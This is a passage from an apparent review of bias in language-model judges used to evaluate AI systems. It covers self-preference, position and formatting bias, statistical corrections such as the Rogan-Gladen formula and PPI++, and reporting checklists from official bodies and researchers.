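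A large comparison may have no strong judge that is unrelated to every system. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to rate models from 17 developers. No judge rated its own developer's models, so each Claude model had two judges and each DeepSeek model had three. This can introduce a new differential bias if some judges are stricter than others. In the Rwandan study, GPT-5 was much harsher than the clinicians and Gemini was much more lenient, so leaving GPT-5 out of one system's average would have raised that system's score. An evaluator who excludes judges should first put the judges' grades on a common scale, using answers that all of them have graded.

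### Swapped order and better prompts

Running each comparison in both orders deals with position bias, which may be a smaller problem than it used to be. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared nine ways of reducing bias on five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. When the two answers were identical, no judge's preference for the first exceeded 4 points. But a judge can easily see that identical answers deserve a tie, so the test shows little about answers that are close but different, where *PRIMEAPE* still found a preference for the first.

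Formatting had a much larger effect. Soumik showed the judges the same content as plain prose and with markdown formatting, such as headings and lists. The net preference for the formatted version was 10 points for GPT-4o, between 40 and 72 for three other judges, and 76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two people shown 30 of these pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, so most of the judges favored formatting far more than those two people did. Swapping the order of the answers doesn't help, but an evaluator could strip the formatting from all of them before grading, unless layout is part of what the test measures.

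Combining a swapped order with a rubric and an instruction to reason step by step gave the best results. On 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, this raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human votes by 11.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5. The gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were too small to distinguish from chance. The highest agreement of any configuration was 71%, from Gemini 2.5 Flash. When ties count as a separate verdict, as they do here, Zheng and colleagues' human graders agreed with one another only 63% of the time on the same benchmark, so a judge can't be expected to do much better.

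None of these changes is aimed at self-preference. Splitting the judge's verdict into separate aspects of quality is meant to reduce that bias, but in Yang and colleagues' test it removed only about a third of the bias on average.

### Disguising the author

Ansari and colleagues found that removing names from the answers does little to reduce the bias. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to disguise the style as well. They gave five judges questions about long stories and articles, each with four possible answers, one of them correct. Each judge then compared its own choice and reasoning with another model's, in both orders. The results cover only pairs in which exactly one choice was correct and the judge gave the same verdict in both orders.

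When a judge's own answer was wrong, the judge was more likely to prefer it if it could identify the answer as its own (a correlation of 0.63). Mahbub and Feng then had another model replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. The judges identified their own answers less often and chose the rival's correct answer more often.

To check whether the new words had made the answers worse, the researchers showed the same altered answers to judges that hadn't written them. Those judges changed their preferences much less. People who compared 500 original and altered answers also rated them equally good.

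Self-preference went back up when Mahbub and Feng went beyond changing two words and had each judge rewrite its rival's answer in its own words, so that both answers sounded like the judge. The main difference left between the answers was what they claimed, and the judge voted for the claim it agreed with. Roytburg and colleagues found the same problem with their swapped wrong answers, and rewording can't fix it without changing the content of the answer.

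Style still mattered to the stronger judges. When Mahbub and Feng attached a judge's own reasoning to the rival's correct choice, the three stronger models became more likely to pick it. Swapping a few words in prose therefore seems worthwhile, and restyling program code in a similar way also helped. But the evaluator is then grading text that the system did not write, and needs to check that the changes haven't affected its quality.

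### Why panels share their mistakes

A panel averages the grades of several judges, and its bias is the average of their biases:

panel bias = bias that all the judges share + average of their individual biases

Averaging scores across a panel of judges reduces self-preference, which differs from judge to judge, but does little to reduce biases that the judges share. Suppose that a panel of three includes Alder's own model, which gives Alder 6 extra points, while the other two judges are neutral. The panel's average gives Alder only 2 extra points. But if Alder writes longer answers and each judge gives it 5 extra points for length, the average also rises by 5 points, and adding a fourth judge with the same bias doesn't change that.

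In the Rwandan study, clinicians and AI judges scored answers from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria. The best single judge, Claude Opus 4.1, matched the clinicians on four criteria, while a panel that weighted all judges equally matched them on only one. The best panel matched them on five, but Williams and colleagues had chosen its weights to fit human grades, mainly by balancing Claude against the lenient Gemini. No judge or panel matched the clinicians on whether an answer might be biased against a demographic group. Nearly all the judges gave every answer a perfect score on this criterion, while the clinicians saw a problem with some of them.

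The judges also agreed with one another more than the clinicians did. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, two AI judges scored 0.53 on average, two clinicians 0.32, and a judge and a clinician 0.22. An evaluator who saw only the 0.53 might conclude that the judges were reliable.

Contreras looked for shared bias in a different way, by asking 25 models to describe their own behaviour and having people and a panel of judges rate how the models actually behaved. On "responsiveness", roughly how engaged and adaptable an assistant is, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings. One explanation is that models share an idea of what a good assistant sounds like and apply it both to themselves and to others. Contreras calls the evidence suggestive because it comes from 25 models and one test that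 only just reached statistical significance.

The same study found a correlation of 0.87 between a response's length and how wordy the judges considered the model, compared with 0.44 for people. But the human ratings were so noisy that their correlation with anything could hardly exceed 0.56, so people may have relied on length nearly as much as the judges did. The Rwandan study gives better evidence. Three of its five judges rewarded longer answers far more than the clinicians did, although GPT-5 and MedGemma did not.

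A more elaborate panel selects its members separately for each answer. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo (2025) trained a program on human grades to predict when each of ten judges would be reliable, based on features such as the text's length, topic and complexity. The program then averaged the grades of the judges it rated most reliable, weighted by their predicted reliability. They report that this followed human rankings more closely than any single judge or fixed panel. The benefit peaked at about five to eight judges. But selection helps only if at least one judge gets the answer right, and none did on demographic bias in Rwanda.

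Clearer criteria may help more than extra judges. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* tested one judge on patients' questions about surgery, using the same explicit four-category scheme as doctors. The judge agreed with the doctors 93.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.85, and was no more generous or harsh than they were overall. Williams and colleagues also point to OpenAI's HealthBench, where GPT-4.1 matched doctors on all 34 types of criteria when it only had to decide whether an answer met a specific requirement. However, Pombal and colleagues found self-preference on HealthBench, so clear criteria do not guarantee a fair comparison.

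### Adjusting the judges towards one another

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, tried to correct each judge without human grades. They started from Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess, in which a model gains points for a win and loses them for a defeat. They then trained a small neural network to adjust how much each of a judge's verdicts counts, so that ten judges' ratings would move closer to their common average. One of the network's inputs is how closely each answer resembles the one the judge would have written itself, a possible sign of self-preference.

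On 100 new questions, the adjustment reduced the spread between the judges' ratings by 63% and raised the average correlation with human ratings from 0.65 to 0.81. Before the adjustment, judges rated themselves from 21% below to 56% above the average rating from the other judges. Afterwards, the range was 15% below to 4% above.

The plain average of the ten judges' original ratings did better still, with a correlation of 0.89. An evaluator who can afford all ten judges therefore doesn't need the network, which is useful mainly for improving a single judge. (Only ten models received ratings, so all these correlations are rough.)

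In a second version, Zhang and colleagues removed the information about the judge's own answer. The ratings moved even closer together, but their correlation with human ratings fell to 0.51, below its starting value. The researchers call this a "false consensus" and also warn that the method could reinforce any bias that most of the judges share.

### The correction formula

An evaluator who has human grades for a sample of answers can correct the total without changing the judge. If the judge passes or fails each answer, two rates describe its errors. The *true-pass rate* is the share of good answers it passes, and the *false-pass rate* is the share of bad answers it passes.

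Take 100 answers, of which 60 are good, and a judge with a true-pass rate of 90% and a false-pass rate of 30%. It passes 54 of the 60 good answers and 12 of the 40 bad ones, so the observed pass rate is 66%. In general:

observed rate = true pass rate × true-pass rate of the judge + (1 − true pass rate) × false-pass rate

Here "true pass rate" means the share of answers that really are good, 60% in this case. Collecting the terms that contain it gives:

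observed rate − false-pass rate = true pass rate × (true-pass rate − false-pass rate)

Dividing both sides by the last bracket gives the correction:

true pass rate = (observed rate − false-pass rate) / (true-pass rate − false-pass rate)

For the 100 answers, that is (66 − 30) / (90 − 30), or 60%, which is correct.

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI judges. Their example judge, which has the same error rates as the one above, overrates any system that is right less than 75% of the time, because the bad answers it passes outnumber the good ones it fails. It underrates any system that is right more than 75% of the time. The bias in a system's score therefore depends on the system's true accuracy,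 even when the judge's error rates are the same for every system.

In simulations with 1,000 answers and 200 human grades, the usual 95% interval around the raw score almost never contained the true value, while the corrected interval did so about 95% of the time. Lee and colleagues also tested the method on real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. The correction brought the average bias close to zero for all six models, but the corrected intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate systems of similar quality.

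The formula also works for pairwise comparisons. In the validation sample for Alder and Birch, the judge picked Alder in 84.2% of the comparisons that Alder deserved to win and in 26.2% of those it deserved to lose. The formula corrects Alder's observed win rate from 54% to 48%. Subtracting the net bias of 6 points gives the same result.

### A lead that shrinks when corrected

Two other invented systems, A and B, each answer 2,000 questions. The judge passes 90% of good answers from both, but it passes 30% of A's bad answers and 20% of B's. The margins in this example are 95% margins, and the calculations treat all samples as independent.

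| | A | B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed pass rate | 74% | 70% | 4.0 ± 2.8 points |
| Judge's true-pass rate | 90% | 90% | |
| Judge's false-pass rate | 30% | 20% | |
| Corrected pass rate | 73.3% | 71.4% | 1.9 ± 4.3 points |

A's corrected rate is (74 − 30) / (90 − 30) = 73.3%, and B's is (70 − 20) / (90 − 20) = 71.4%. A's lead has fallen from 4 points to 1.9. The margin of error has grown, because dividing by 0.6 for A and 0.7 for B also enlarges the random noise. Even if the evaluator knows the judge's error rates exactly, the data no longer show that A is ahead.

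In practice, the evaluator has to estimate the error rates. The most important one here is A's false-pass rate. If it is 34%, A's corrected pass rate is (74 − 34) / (90 − 34) = 71.4%, the same as B's. A leads if the false-pass rate is lower than 34%, and B leads if it is higher.

Suppose people check 100 of A's bad answers and find that the judge passed 30. The estimated rate is 30%, give or take 9 points, so the true rate could easily be 34%. A would lead by 5.4 points if the rate were 21%, the bottom of the range, and B would lead by 2.8 points if it were 39%, the top.

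To exclude 34%, people would need to check about 500 bad answers from A. Only about a quarter of A's answers are bad, so they would have to grade nearly 1,900 of the 2,000 to find that many, and the evaluator would hardly need the judge. Lee and colleagues save some effort by starting with a small pilot sample, then collecting more of whichever kind of answer, good or bad, adds more to the uncertainty. That helps only if the evaluator can find more bad answers without grading everything.

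### Combining many judge grades with a few human ones

*Prediction-powered inference*, a statistical method from 2023, uses the human grades in a different way. The judge grades everything, people grade a random sample, and the evaluator adjusts the judge's overall rate by the average difference between the two on that sample:

estimate = judge's rate on all answers + (human rate on the sample − judge's rate on the sample)

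For example, suppose people grade 200 of A's answers and pass 73%, while the judge passes 75% of the same 200. The judge's pass rate is 2 points too high, so subtracting 2 points from 74% gives an estimate of 72%.

If the judge is poor, the adjustment can add more noise than it removes. A later version called PPI++ therefore gives the judge a weight:

estimate = human rate on the sample + weight × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate on the sample)

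A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 uses only the human grades. The method uses the weight that gives the smallest margin of error. For a judge with A's error rates, that weight is about 0.6, so the estimate is 73% + 0.6 × (74% − 75%), or 72.4%.

Suppose that the evaluator can pay for 400 human grades, and spends them on 200 random answers from A and 200 from B. These are the margins on the difference between the two systems:

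| Method | Margin on A's lead |
|---|---|
| Correction formula | ± 11.3 points |
| Human grades alone, without the judge | ± 8.8 points |
| PPI++ | ± 6.9 points |

The formula does worse than using the human grades alone, because it uses them only to measure the judge's errors and ignores their direct evidence of how many answers are good. PPI++ uses both kinds of information, but its margin is still far too wide to confirm a 2-point lead. The 400 human grades would cost about $3,700 at $9.17 each, the cost of a clinician's evaluation in the Rwandan study.

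Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad answers must be right at least 85% of the time before the formula can beat human grades alone, however many answers the judge grades. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker models. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, where the judge's task is easier.

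The formula has an advantage over prediction-powered inference when the validation sample contains extra bad answers, which evaluators sometimes add to learn more about the judge's mistakes. If half the sample is bad, people pass 50% of it, while a judge with A's error rates passes 60%. Prediction-powered inference in its original form then subtracts the 10-point difference from A's observed 74% and gives 64%, more than 9 points too low. The formula still gives 73.3%, because the judge's error rates haven't changed.

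### One validation sample for several systems

The formula needs only the judge's error rates. Lee and colleagues show that error rates measured once can be used for every system as long as the judge's verdict depends only on whether the answer is good. Reusing them therefore assumes that there is no differential bias. This assumption fails if the judge has self-preference or misses one system's mistakes more often than another's.

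In the example, suppose the evaluator pools equal numbers of bad answers from A and B and finds a false-pass rate of 25%. Using this rate in the formula for both systems gives A 75.4% and B 69.2%, a lead of 6.2 points, give or take 4.3, when the correct lead is 1.9. The shared correction moves the lead further from the correct value than the raw result was, and makes it look statistically sound.

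Fiedler found the same thing in real data. Here are the results for Mistral Large as the judge, in percentage points with 95% intervals. Positive numbers mean Gemma is ahead.

| Method | Biology (true gap +4.8) | Maths (true gap +0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge grades | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Formula, shared sample | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Formula, one sample per system | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
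| PPI++, one sample per system | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

In biology, the shared correction made a wrong result much worse. Using separate samples avoided the false certainty, but the formula's interval then covered almost every possible outcome. PPI++ identified the right leader but overestimated the lead threefold. With a judge this weak, PPI++ relies almost entirely on the human-graded sample (here, answers graded against the answer key), so any chance difference between that sample and the rest affects its estimate.

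Before any correction, Fiedler recommends subtracting the judge's false-pass rate from its true-pass rate for each system separately. A perfect judge scores 100 points, and one that guesses scores 0. In biology, Mistral Large scored 9 points when judging Gemma's answers and 38 when judging Qwen's. The correction formula divides by this score, so a score of 9 points (0.09) multiplies any error by about eleven. The difference between the two scores also suggests that the judge's error rates should be estimated from a separate sample for each system.

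A shared correction can mislead even when the judge passes the check. In maths, Mistral Large, as the judge, scored 40 points on Gemma's answers and 52 on Qwen's, a difference that could have been due to chance. The shared correction still gave Qwen a clear lead, although the two systems were practically tied. When systems are that close, the evaluator needs a separate validation sample for each, even if the judge appears to treat them alike.

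### When the correction itself goes wrong

A correction is reliable only if the validation sample represents the answers under test. Suppose the judge passes 30% of A's bad answers overall but only 20% of its bad answers to easy questions, and the sample contains only easy questions. The formula then gives A 77.1% and a lead of 5.7 points over B, larger than the raw lead. Fiedler's check can't detect this error because it uses the same sample. The best protection is to draw the sample at random from the answers under test.

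Lee and colleagues assume that people either agree on which answers are good or have a rule for settling disputes. The clinicians in Rwanda often disagreed and showed their own version of family preference. Their odds of giving a higher score were 2.65 times as great when another clinician had written the answer, although some of those answers may have deserved it. Even a small human bias can matter as much as the judge's. If human graders wrongly fail 5% of A's good answers and make no mistakes with B's, the judge's false-pass rate for A appears to be 37%, past the tipping point. A's corrected rate falls to 69.7%, and B takes the lead. If the graders make the same mistake with both systems, both rates fall and A stays slightly ahead.

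The judge's error rates may also change when the company behind it updates the model. Suppose an update lowers the false-pass rate for A's answers from 30% to 25% and changes nothing else. The judge now passes 72.7% of A's answers. An evaluator who corrects that figure using the old 30% rate gets 71.1%, which puts A just below B even though A's answers haven't changed. This is the easiest of the three problems to fix, because the evaluator can keep the human-graded answers, run the new version of the judge on them, and recalculate its error rates without paying for new human grades.

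## What are evaluators asked to disclose about a judge?

An evaluator who can't afford enough human grades to correct a result can still tell readers which judge produced it and what mistakes that judge tends to make. Government bodies and researchers have published lists of what to report. Most are voluntary, and they go into much more detail about the judge than about what its bias means for the published score.

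### What official bodies ask for

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (AAIMES Network) has added a series of posts by its members to its July 2026 guide. One of them, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which appears on the Canadian government's website, proposes that evaluators who use an AI judge publish its prompt and model version, explain why they chose this method, and report how far people checked the grades. It also warns that a judge can skew a result in one direction, for instance by repeatedly misclassifying the same kind of answer when counting how often a model refuses requests. It suggests having people spot-check the grades.

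The AAIMES Network also wants evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer of the tested system, but this doesn't cover the judge's connection to that developer. For example, a university group with no ties to OpenAI could use one OpenAI model to grade another and truthfully report no conflict of interest.

The same post recommends a confidence interval for almost every result. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, and the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%. That interval covers only how much the score might change with a different set of similar questions, so the evaluator still has to report the judge's bias separately.

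Evaluators may keep some things secret, such as test questions about weapons, methods for getting round a model's safeguards, and questions that developers could use as training data. A judge's rubric might fall under this exception if it contains dangerous answers, but the judge's error rates presumably would not.

The network's July guide to running evaluations advises outside evaluators to compare automated grades with human ones on a representative sample and to check the grader for bias. It also says that evaluators who revise the rubric between runs should record what they changed, why, and how the change affected the results. Without such a record, an evaluator could try several rubrics and keep the one that makes a favoured system look best. The guide doesn't cover how to interpret results, so an evaluator who follows it may find a bias but get no advice about the score.

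The US draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, has a section on analysing and reporting results. According to Smith's summary, the draft's practice on qualified claims concerns the scope of a result, not errors by the judge. NIST released the draft, which it describes as voluntary to adopt, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. In July the international network still linked to the January draft.

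The closest thing to an obligation is in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. According to the network's July guide, Appendix 3 of the code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate three things:

- *Internal validity* means that the result reflects how the systems behaved in the test and not a flaw in the method. A judge that favours one system is such a flaw.
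- *External validity* means that the result carries over to real conditions.
- *Reproducibility* means that others can repeat the evaluation and get the same result. A biased judge can pass this test easily, because its bias is the same each time.

Developers choose whether to sign the code, which helps them comply with the EU's AI Act, but the Act itself is binding law. An independent group that ranks other companies' models has no duties under the code.

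### Agreement corrected for chance

The figure evaluators most often report about a judge is its rate of agreement with people, but a judge can score well on this measure while missing every bad answer. If people rate 90 of 100 answers as good and the judge passes all 100, it agrees with them 90% of the time.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that luck alone would produce:

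kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (100% − agreement expected by chance)

The judge that passes everything agrees with people 90% of the time but gets a kappa of 0, because it could reach the same agreement without reading the answers.

In the validation sample for Alder and Birch, the judge and the human graders agreed on 394 of 500 comparisons, or 78.8%. The judge picked Alder 54% of the time and the human graders picked it 48% of the time. If both had picked at those rates without reading the answers, they would have agreed on Alder in 54% × 48% = 25.9% of cases and on Birch in 46% × 52% = 23.9%, for a total of 49.8%. Kappa is therefore (78.8 − 49.8) / (100 − 49.8), or 0.58.

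Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, reports that Google's October 2026 guidance on auditing judges makes three recommendations. Developers should have the judge grade the same answer several times to check whether its scores are stable. They should compare its grades with those of human experts, correcting for chance agreement. They should also use at least two different models as judges, and may give each criterion to a separate judge so that good formatting doesn't raise the grade for accuracy.

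Like the raw percentage, kappa doesn't show which system the judge's mistakes helped. If Alder had 38 undeserved wins and 68 undeserved losses, instead of 68 and 38, the judge would favour Birch by 6 points, but kappa would only fall from 0.58 to 0.57.

### The 21-judge study and its protocol

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine companies in March and April 2026 and collected about 541,000 verdicts. They used three benchmarks, among them MT-Bench, which records people's preferences, and JudgeBench, whose labels reflect objective correctness. These are the results for six of the judges:

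| Judge | Agreement with people, MT-Bench | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Position bias, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.038 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.083 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.057 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.5% | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.192 |

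The judges look almost equally good in the first column but very different on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B has the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench and the second-lowest on JudgeBench, so an evaluator can't report a judge's kappa from one kind of task as its kappa for another.

On MT-Bench, every judge's kappa was at least 0.33 below its raw agreement. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance, which can explain only part of it. Their percentages exclude comparisons that people called a tie, but their kappas apparently include them. With three equally likely verdicts, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77, and a kappa of 0.51 corresponds to about 67% agreement. That is close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 when they counted ties. An evaluator who reports kappa should therefore also say how they treated ties.

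The researchers turned their findings into a Minimum Viable Validation Protocol, a set of checks to run before using a judge:

1. Report kappa or a similar measure as the main figure for agreement with people.
2. Show every pair of answers in both orders and report the position bias, which is the distance between 0.5 and the share of wins that go to one position.
3. Have the judge grade the same items at least three times, with its randomness setting at zero and no stored replies.
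4. Test the judge on at least two benchmarks, one about preferences and one about correct answers.
5. If the judge agrees with itself more than 0.95 on the repeated runs, check that its position bias is below 0.10 before calling it reliable.

The last check is there because a judge that always picks the first answer is perfectly repeatable. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability in the study, 0.992, but it chose the answer in the same position in about 69% of its verdicts. A developer who followed only the stability part of Google's advice would have rated it very highly. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeatability of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125. These two were the only failures among the 16 judges that Norman and colleagues tested for both repeatability and position bias. Across all 21 judges, 19 had a position bias below 0.10.

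The rate at which a judge changes its verdict when the answers swap places is also worth reporting, because a judge with a low position bias can still give unstable verdicts. A preference for the first answer on some questions can cancel out a preference for the second on others. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o-mini had a position bias of only 0.047 but changed its verdict on 12.7% of pairs when the answers were swapped. On JudgeBench, it changed its verdict on 38% of pairs.

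Norman and colleagues advise evaluators to give length bias less prominence in standard pairwise comparisons, because the correlation between length difference and verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. But the preference for length in *PRIMEAPE* appeared in pairs that people had called a tie, where length is more likely to decide the verdict, so an evaluator comparing systems of similar quality should still check for it.

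The protocol sets no minimum kappa and has no test for self-preference, so an evaluator can complete all five steps and still use a judge that favours its own answers. The researchers also switched off the separate reasoning stage in the models that have one, and those judges may behave differently with it on.

### Choosing between identical answers

Light sensors produce a small current even in complete darkness, which engineers call dark current. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, use the term for a judge that picks a winner when both answers are exactly the same. Their audit has three requirements:

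- No more than 1% of the judge's replies may be unusable. Otherwise the audit stops with the verdict HOLD.
- When the two answers are identical, the judge should declare a tie. The upper confidence limit on its rate of false preferences must be below 5%.
- When a benchmark lists one answer as better, the judge should choose it. The lower confidence limit on its success rate must be at least 75%, and a tie counts as a failure.

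The upper limits make the audit stricter than the observed rates suggest. A judge with no false preferences in 102 trials has an upper limit of 2.9%, because a judge with a true rate of 2.9% would still have none in 102 trials about 5% of the time. A judge with two false preferences has an observed rate of only 2%, but its upper limit is 6%, so it fails. Usami and colleagues stress that a failure means there is too little evidence of a low rate and doesn't prove a defect.

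They gave each judge a neutral instruction and a stricter one that led some judges to declare more ties. Each combination of judge and instruction counted separately:

| Test | Combinations | Met both limits |
|---|---|---|
| 102 benchmark questions, two judges | 4 | 2 |
| The same questions, two other judges | 4 | 3 |
| 96 programming tasks, three judges | 6 | 6 |
| 485 further benchmark questions, one judge | 2 | 2 |

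The two failures in the first row occurred because both judges, under the strict instruction, too often failed to pick the better of two different answers. Dark current was not the cause, since none of the four combinations ever preferred one of two identical answers. Under the strict instruction, Qwen2.5-32B's ties rose from 1 to 67 in 204 comparisons, while its wrong choices fell from 35 to 16.

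Whether that makes it a worse judge depends on the penalty for a tie. If a wrong choice and the judge's single unusable reply each carry a penalty of 1, the strict instruction is better only when the penalty for a tie is below about 0.27. An evaluator who can send ties to human graders might set it that low, but one who needs a winner every time would not. Usami and colleagues propose that evaluators state these penalties before they choose a judge, though they haven't shown that doing so leads to better decisions.

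An overall pass can also hide a weak area. The judge in the last row chose the better answer 80% of the time under the strict instruction, but only 38% of the time on questions about following precise instructions (58 of 154 comparisons). In an earlier experiment, Llama 3.1 8B had an overall false-preference rate of 67%, but it correctly declared a tie on all 40 pairs of identical text and wrongly picked a winner in all 80 comparisons of two blank answers.

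The audit is a good check for a basic malfunction, and it needs no human grades for the identical pairs. It can't detect self-preference or a bias toward length or formatting, because two copies of an answer have the same author, length and formatting.

### Reliability figures that describe the test

Some reliability measures are tempting to publish because they need no human grades, but they can reveal little about a judge, as Zhu (2026) shows in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded 180 short science answers against checklists of ten points each, and Zhu knew the correct grade for every point. KR-20, a standard measure of how consistently the points on a checklist separate good answers from bad ones, was 0.5223 for the judge's grades and 0.5231 for the correct grades.

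A reader who saw a reliability of 0.52 would think the judge was mediocre, although a perfect judge would have got the same figure. In simulations, Zhu kept the judge's error rate at 4.72% and changed only how much the answers differed in quality, and the reliability coefficient KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68.

Zhu makes four recommendations for any report on a judge. Evaluators should describe the set of answers used to calculate a reliability figure, and print next to that figure the one that error-free grades would give. They should not present a statistic called the dependability index as if it were accuracy. They should also report how often the judge wrongly passes and wrongly fails an answer, overall and for each point on the checklist.

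Only the last of these describes the judge itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrongly passed 10.4% of the checklist points that an answer had missed and wrongly failed 0.1% of those it had made, which raised the average grade by about half a point out of ten. Five of the 130 points accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so an evaluator would know which ones to rewrite. The correction formula also uses these two error rates, so a reader who has them can adjust the score without the evaluator's help, provided the rates hold for the system being evaluated.

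### Cards and checklists

Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, take a broader approach. ("LLJ" is their abbreviation for a language model used as a judge.) They ask 45 questions, arranged on five cards:

| Card | What the evaluator reports |
|---|---|
| Context | The field of use and its risks, the task, the source of the graded material, the intended audience, who pays for the work, and the background of the team |
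| Evaluation criteria | What the evaluation should measure, where the criteria come from, what they miss and whose values they reflect |
| Prototyping | The test set, the judges and prompts tried and their results, tests of validity and reliability, and the reason for stopping |
| Pipeline | The judge's family, version, size, settings and date of access, the reason for choosing it, the full prompt, the cost, and how the final score is calculated |
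| Evaluation | The comparison with people or other measures, results for subgroups, limitations, plans for rechecking the judge, and the harm that wrong results could do |

Two of these items are easy to overlook. The date of access matters because a company can update a model without changing its name. The record of judges and prompts tried lets readers see whether the evaluator chose the judge and prompt that gave the most convenient results.

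The cards set no thresholds. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that how good a judge must be depends on the task, and that moderate agreement with people may be acceptable for some purposes. That is reasonable, but without thresholds, an evaluator can answer all 45 questions honestly and still be using a very poor judge.

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) offers a shorter checklist. It reviews 33 papers that used AI judges in multilingual research or in languages with little training data. Eight of the papers had no check on the judge, and some of the others had checked it only in English, where a check is least needed. Evaluators who use the checklist therefore state, for each language, whether they validated the judge, had people grade at least a sample, and gave a confidence estimate. They also state whether they used more than one judge and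 whether a simpler measure would have worked as well.

The same paper's recommendations include a warning that self-preference is a particular danger in languages that only a few models handle well, because those models may have to both write the answers and grade them. The checklist covers conflicts of interest among the human graders but not self-preference.

### What the lists have in common

The table compares the AAIMES Network's post with the researchers' lists.

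| Source | Judge's identity and version | Prompt | Judge's relation to the tested model | Agreement with people, corrected for chance | Measured bias | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAIMES Network | Yes | Yes | No, only the evaluator's ties | No, only the extent of human checks | Possible sources of error | General caveats |
| Chehbouni and colleagues | Yes, with date of access | Yes | No | Comparison with people, by any measure | Tests of the evaluator's choice | Possible harm from wrong results |
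| *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* | No | No | No | Validation in each language, by any measure | No | No |
| Usami and colleagues | Yes, with all software settings | Yes | No | No, agreement with benchmark labels | Preference between identical answers | Cost of the judge's mistakes |
| Norman and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes | Position bias | No |
| Zhu | No | No | No | No, error rates against known answers | Wrong passes and wrong fails | No |

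None of the six lists includes how the judge is related to the models it grades, although self-preference and family preference depend on that relationship. Readers can't always work it out from the judge's name. WalledGuard, a model that grades the safety of answers, is built on Alibaba's Qwen, and Prometheus, another specialised judge, is built on Meta's Llama. A reader who didn't know this could think either judge was unrelated to the models in a comparison that included its own family. One more line in each list would solve the problem and add almost no work for the evaluator.

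The last column is nearly as empty. Usami and colleagues come closest to filling it, but how serious a judge's mistakes are is different from how much they change a published score. For Alder and Birch, a reader needs to know that the judge favoured Alder by about 6 points and that 4 points would be enough to reverse the result. An evaluator could complete any of these lists without giving either number.

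### When the judge turns out to be biased

If the evaluator of Alder and Birch finds the 6-point bias before publication, the AAIMES Network and the researchers leave them free to correct, qualify, flag or reject the result.

The only automatic consequence in any of the lists is the dark current audit's HOLD, which is triggered by unusable replies rather than by bias. Devstral Small 2 wrapped 211 of its 612 replies in formatting that the audit didn't allow, so Usami and colleagues published no estimate of its bias or accuracy. They also excluded a version of gpt-oss with 5.4% unusable replies, although it had chosen the better answer 98% of the time under the neutral instruction. A judge that too often prefers one of two identical answers only goes uncertified, and the audit doesn't cover scores that an evaluator has already produced with it.

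Similarly, under the threshold in the 21-judge study, an evaluator shouldn't call a very repeatable judge reliable if its position bias is above 0.10. Norman and colleagues don't say whether the evaluator may still publish a ranking based on that judge's verdicts, perhaps after averaging them over the two orders, which would remove much of the bias.

Other advice applies only before the grading starts. The multilingual checklist recommends an AI judge only where no other measure is at least as good, and advises against one that is likely to rely on its own knowledge over the reference answers. Chehbouni and colleagues suggest a small trial, after which the evaluator can change the prompt, the judge or even the definition of what they are measuring. Evaluators who discover the bias after grading 100,000 answers get less help. On the cards, they are asked to disclose the evaluation's limitations,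 which they could do in one sentence in an appendix.

According to Lagonsin, Google advises comparing two judges. Disagreement between them can reveal a problem, but it doesn't show which judge to believe. The comparison also misses any bias they share.

The AAIMES Network does say that human spot checks can catch and fix a judge's systematic mistakes. But fixing the checked grades doesn't correct the others, and the post gives no sample size or threshold of bias above which correction is necessary.

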